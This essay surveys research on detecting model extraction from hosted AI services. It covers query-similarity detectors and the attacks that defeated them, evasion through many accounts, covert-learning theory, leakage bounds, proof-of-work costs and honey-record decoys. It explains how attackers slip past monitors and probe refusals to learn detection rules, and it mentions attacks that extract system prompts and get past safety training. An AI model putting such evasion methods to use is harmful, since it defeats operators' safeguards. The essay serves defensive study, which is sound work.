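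In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) assume that attackers know how an intrusion detector works. Once many sites run the same detector, its code will leak. Attackers can also predict what the detector treats as normal by recording how the same programs behave on similar machines.

This reasoning is weaker for an AI company, whose detector runs only on its own servers. Its record of normal traffic is private too, and public collections such as WildChat give outsiders only a rough idea of it. But published research reveals which methods a company is likely to use, and an employee could leak the details.

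Customers can also learn about a service's rule for refusing queries by seeing which ones it refuses and which it answers. Each refusal or answer reveals at most one bit about the rule, but a few bits can be enough. Someone looking for a threshold among 1,000 possible values can find it in ten tests by halving the range each time.

The operator can make these tests harder. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) suggests waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker doesn't know which query caused the ban. If an operator judges queries in windows of 1,500 and bans accounts a few days later, the attacker learns about one bit per account instead of one per query. However, the delay also gives the attacker a few more days to collect answers.

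An error message that helps a wrongly blocked customer to complain also gives an attacker this kind of information.

### Mimicry on a file server

Wagner and Soto use the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion that looks like normal activity to the detector. They studied pH, a detector that monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. In essence, pH learns which runs of six consecutive calls occur in normal use and treats other runs as suspicious.

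They started with an existing file-server attack that pH detected. They could not disguise this attack because three of its calls never appeared in the server's normal activity, so they chose eight calls that would do similar damage. A search program then placed these among nearly 130 harmless calls so that every run of six calls looked normal. Finding the sequence took a few hours.

Wagner and Soto tested one attack on one program and one detector. They checked the disguised sequence with a related detection program but did not carry out the full attack. They assumed the intruder had already taken control of the server without making any unusual calls. In their view, the experiment shows that there is a risk but not how large it is.

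The cost of the disguise would matter more to someone copying an AI model. Extra system calls are practically free, but a copier who padded at the same ratio would pay for about 17 queries to get one useful answer.

However, a copier may need much less padding. Wagner and Soto advise designers to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, since an attacker can imitate anything in it. This is feasible for a file server, which does only a few things, but not for a chatbot, whose customers ask about almost everything.

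### Detectors of similar queries

More recent evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Tiny changes to a photograph of a dog might make a classifier label it a cat. An attacker who can only query the classifier usually has to try many slightly different versions of the picture.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for these near-copies. It stores each account's recent queries and flags a new query if its average distance to the most similar stored queries is too small. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. The detector still worked when they attacked it themselves by rotating or otherwise transforming each picture before sending it.

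Four years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues defeated this detector and three others in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Their attacks used the service's refusals and bans to determine how similar two queries could be without causing an alarm, then stayed within that limit. Against each of the four detectors, the best attack's success rate rose from close to 0% to almost 100%. The success rate remained high against several modified versions of the detectors.

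Such reversals are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers. A detector that withstands its designers' own attacks may therefore still fail against other people's, so such tests are weak evidence of robustness. The same caution applies to the small test in which Liu and colleagues' window detector still caught most evasive attackers.

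These results do not transfer directly to extraction. Someone making an adversarial example needs only one image that works, and can sometimes develop it on a different model without querying the target. A distiller needs thousands of answers from the target, which should make detection easier. But the four detectors rely on the attacker having to send near-copies of earlier queries, and a distiller can ask a different question every time, which would evade the detectors without the distiller learning their rules.

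### How false positives limit detection

Operators can catch more attackers by counting less similar queries as matches, but this also flags more innocent ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper limit on the detection rate of such detectors. Suppose the attacker alters an innocent picture by random changes of total size s. Let M be the average distance between two innocent pictures, and f the false positive rate. The detector's encoder may stretch some distances more than others, and K is the ratio of the most to the least stretching. Their result is equivalent to

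detection rate ≤ probability that s ≤ K · M / (1 − f)

For example, if K is 1, M is 10 and f is 1%, the right-hand side of the inequality inside the probability is about 10.1. If half of the attacker's changes are larger than this, the detector can catch at most half of all the changes. If all the changes are smaller, the formula sets no limit below 100%.

The formula is less informative about practical detectors than it may seem. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% only lowers the cut-off from 10.10 to 10.01. The limit also matters only when the attacker's changes are at least about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures.

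In experiments with up to a million pictures, Hooda and colleagues tested the encoders of two of the detectors that Feng and colleagues had defeated. A higher detection rate always came with a higher false positive rate, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker made larger changes to the pictures.

A distiller's questions may differ from each other as much as honest customers' questions do, in which case no similarity threshold can separate the two groups.

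### The price of more identities

Feng and colleagues consider it trivial to defeat a detector that judges each account separately, because attackers can open many accounts at little cost. Chen and colleagues, however, expected attackers to open new accounts, and measured their detector's success by how many accounts an attacker would need.

According to Hooda and colleagues, the extraction detector SEAT can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. That might discourage a student working alone, but the extraction campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts, and resellers replace accounts that Anthropic bans.

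An operator can instead compare each query with those from every account. Blacklight, one of the four defeated detectors, does this and refuses queries that match, so opening more accounts doesn't help. It clears its stored queries about once a day. Its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack. Feng and colleagues avoided the wait by making their queries different enough not to match.

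Comparing queries across all accounts can also cause many false alarms on a large service. Suppose two unrelated innocent queries match with a probability of one in a billion, and the operator stores 100 million queries. A new innocent query would then have about a 10% chance of matching at least one of them. Chatbot users probably repeat each other far more often, since thousands of people ask for help with a cover letter. Refusing every query that matches would therefore be unworkable, but an operator could use matches to support other evidence that accounts belong together.

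Honey records, as explained earlier, work however many accounts the attacker uses.

### Karchmer's theorem

Ari Karchmer, a computer scientist at Boston University, proved that for some simple models no detector that relies only on queries can work, however well it is designed. The proof, in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), covers defences that try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. The defeated detectors might still have failed because they were badly designed.

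Karchmer calls a defence "complete" if honest customers can use the model freely, and "sound" if it catches extractors and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Roughly, a complete defence has few false positives and a sound one has few misses.

The theorem applies to models that can be represented by a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input. The tree's size must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. For these models, no efficient defence that meets a basic standard of completeness can also be sound, unless a particular cryptographic assumption is false.

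The assumption concerns a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone chooses a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings of the same length, labeling each one by whether the number of positions where it and the secret both contain a 1 is odd or even. Anyone can find the secret by solving a set of linear equations if every label is right, but no one knows a fast method when a share of the labels are wrong. The theorem needs a strong version of the assumption, in which solving the puzzle is infeasible even with far more computing time than an efficient monitor has.

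*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) introduced the method of attack. The extractor combines each query with a mask built from such puzzles. The masked queries look random to anyone watching, but the extractor can interpret the answers because it knows the secrets behind the masks. An efficient monitor that sees every query and answer learns no more about the model than it could from random examples.

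The same attack works against every efficient defence of this kind, even if the extractor knows nothing about the detector, so keeping the detector's rule secret would not help.

The theorem does not cover large language models. They are much more complicated than these decision trees, and an attack that copies a simple model may not work on a complicated one. The masked queries in the original method look like random strings of bits, which would stand out among a chatbot's normal prompts. Karchmer extended the method to some less uniform inputs, but only when the parts of the input are independent of each other and the model's answer depends on very few of them. Words in a sentence are not independent. The theorem also does not cover evidence from outside the queries, such as shared payment cards or honey records.

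This offers chatbot operators little reassurance, though. Canetti and Karchmer point out that covert learning is meaningful only when learning from random examples is hard. Student language models learn a great deal from ordinary questions and answers, so someone distilling a chatbot may not need to disguise their queries cryptographically.

### How much each answer reveals

Some researchers think that extraction is inevitable. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, cites an argument by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that any reasonably accurate model leaks information that enables extraction. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) found that one defence was not secure against traditional algorithms that learn from examples without choosing them. The paper suggests that a provider might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

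But inevitable leakage may still be slow enough for an operator to notice or too expensive to be worthwhile. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), calculated the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. For a secret containing B bits of information, their result is

number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) · B − 1) / I

where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, and I is the average number of bits that one response reveals about the secret. If responses reveal half as much, the attacker needs at least twice as many.

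For example, a random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits. An attacker who accepts a 10% chance of failure needs at least 290 queries if each response reveals a tenth of a bit, even if the queries are split among 290 accounts. But if the model recites the number, one query is enough to reveal all 33 bits. The formula therefore gives an operator some reassurance only about slow leaks.

An operator can't rule out that a model will recite its training data by showing that outsiders do badly at membership inference, which is telling whether a model trained on a given text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* shows that a limit on how well someone can do this does not limit how much text they can extract.

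Kaneko and Baldwin tested their theory on seven language models. The attackers tried to obtain hidden system prompts, get past safety training, or recover articles the researchers had made a model forget. They needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answers, about 100 when they also saw the model's token scores, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. Attackers came close to the theoretical minimum when they adjusted their queries in response to earlier answers, and needed far more queries otherwise.

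These results support hiding scores and reasoning, but none of the experiments involved distillation. A distiller is not looking for one particular secret and can benefit from a student that learns only part of what the teacher can do.

The best direct evidence on how much evasion weakens model copying is still the test by Liu and colleagues, in which copies made with disguised queries lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. A copier might accept that loss or make up for it by buying more answers.

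### Charging in computing time

An operator can also make extraction require more computation. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives each answer. In tests on image classifiers, extraction took up to 100 times as much computation, while ordinary use took less than twice as much.

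The puzzle is to find text that, when combined with a string from the server, produces a hash starting with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, but the server can check the solution with a single calculation. The server estimates how much the account has learned about the model and raises k as that estimate grows. In the tests, the estimate rose up to seven times faster for attackers than for legitimate users.

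An attacker who knows about the scheme can choose queries that the server rates as revealing little. But such queries usually do reveal little, so they are less useful for training a copy. Dziedzic and colleagues designed attacks of this kind and found that this tradeoff made them less effective. The scheme burdens users according to how much their queries reveal, so making queries look normal is not enough. This is probably the strongest reply to the claim that a disguised attacker still gets what they want.

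Several obstacles make the scheme hard to use for a chatbot. It estimates what an account has learned by having a group of models vote on the label for each picture, and it isn't obvious how to do the same for a page of text. It also has to recognise the same customer over time, because someone who divides the work among new accounts gets easier puzzles. Finally, the tests were based on the assumption that legitimate users send typical pictures in a random order, whereas the insurer sends one template all year.

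Rival AI laboratories also have plenty of computing time. If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February campaigns had required a 20-second puzzle, solving them all would have taken about 89,000 hours on one processor. At an assumed price of five cents an hour, that would have cost under $5,000, while every honest user would have to wait 20 seconds for an answer. Raising the price of suspicious queries would probably deter a laboratory more.

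### Decoys the attacker has to find

Knowing that an operator uses decoys helps an attacker less than knowing which items are decoys. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, applied this idea by building decoys into image classifiers. They trained a model to give a particular wrong label whenever it sees a secret pattern, called a trapdoor. An attacker searching for a small change to an image that produces that label will tend to find the trapdoor first, because it is easier to exploit than the model's natural weaknesses. The detector recognises the attack because the model's internal activity resembles its activity when the trapdoor is present.

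Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could inspect the model but not the detector. In the main tests, trapdoors protecting every label caught at least 94% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%, which would be far too high for most services. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

Nicholas Carlini, who had also worked on the detector of similar queries, designed attacks specifically for trapdoors before the final version of the paper appeared. One attack reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% while changing the pictures no more than the original attacks did. The AUC fell to 0.02, so the detector almost always rated the attacks as less suspicious than innocent pictures. A defender could respond by flagging inputs that look unusually innocent, but an attacker who learned of this could aim for a score between the two extremes.

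Shan and colleagues responded by using several trapdoors and randomly varying which parts of the model's activity the detector examines. Their early results suggested this might help. They also noted that the owner can replace a trapdoor and its detector if an attacker discovers them.

Carlini's success shows the risk of relying on a decoy that attackers can study on their own computers for as long as they like. The trapdoor attacker had the whole model and could keep adjusting a picture before submitting it. But a customer trying to extract text from a hosted model can't examine a honey record without setting off the alarm on outputs.

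An attacker who obtained the list of honey records could avoid asking about the people in them by name. The operator could replace records in a retrieval store the same day, but would have to wait until the next round of training to replace records in training data, unless they had kept some memorised decoys off the list. The list would help much less with bulk extraction, because the attacker can't choose which records to extract.

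An operator can also reveal its honey records by responding too quickly. If it bans an account as soon as one appears, the attacker can guess that the last record was fake. Waiting until the account has received 1,000 more records leaves the attacker with about 1,000 candidates, but also gives the attacker those extra records.
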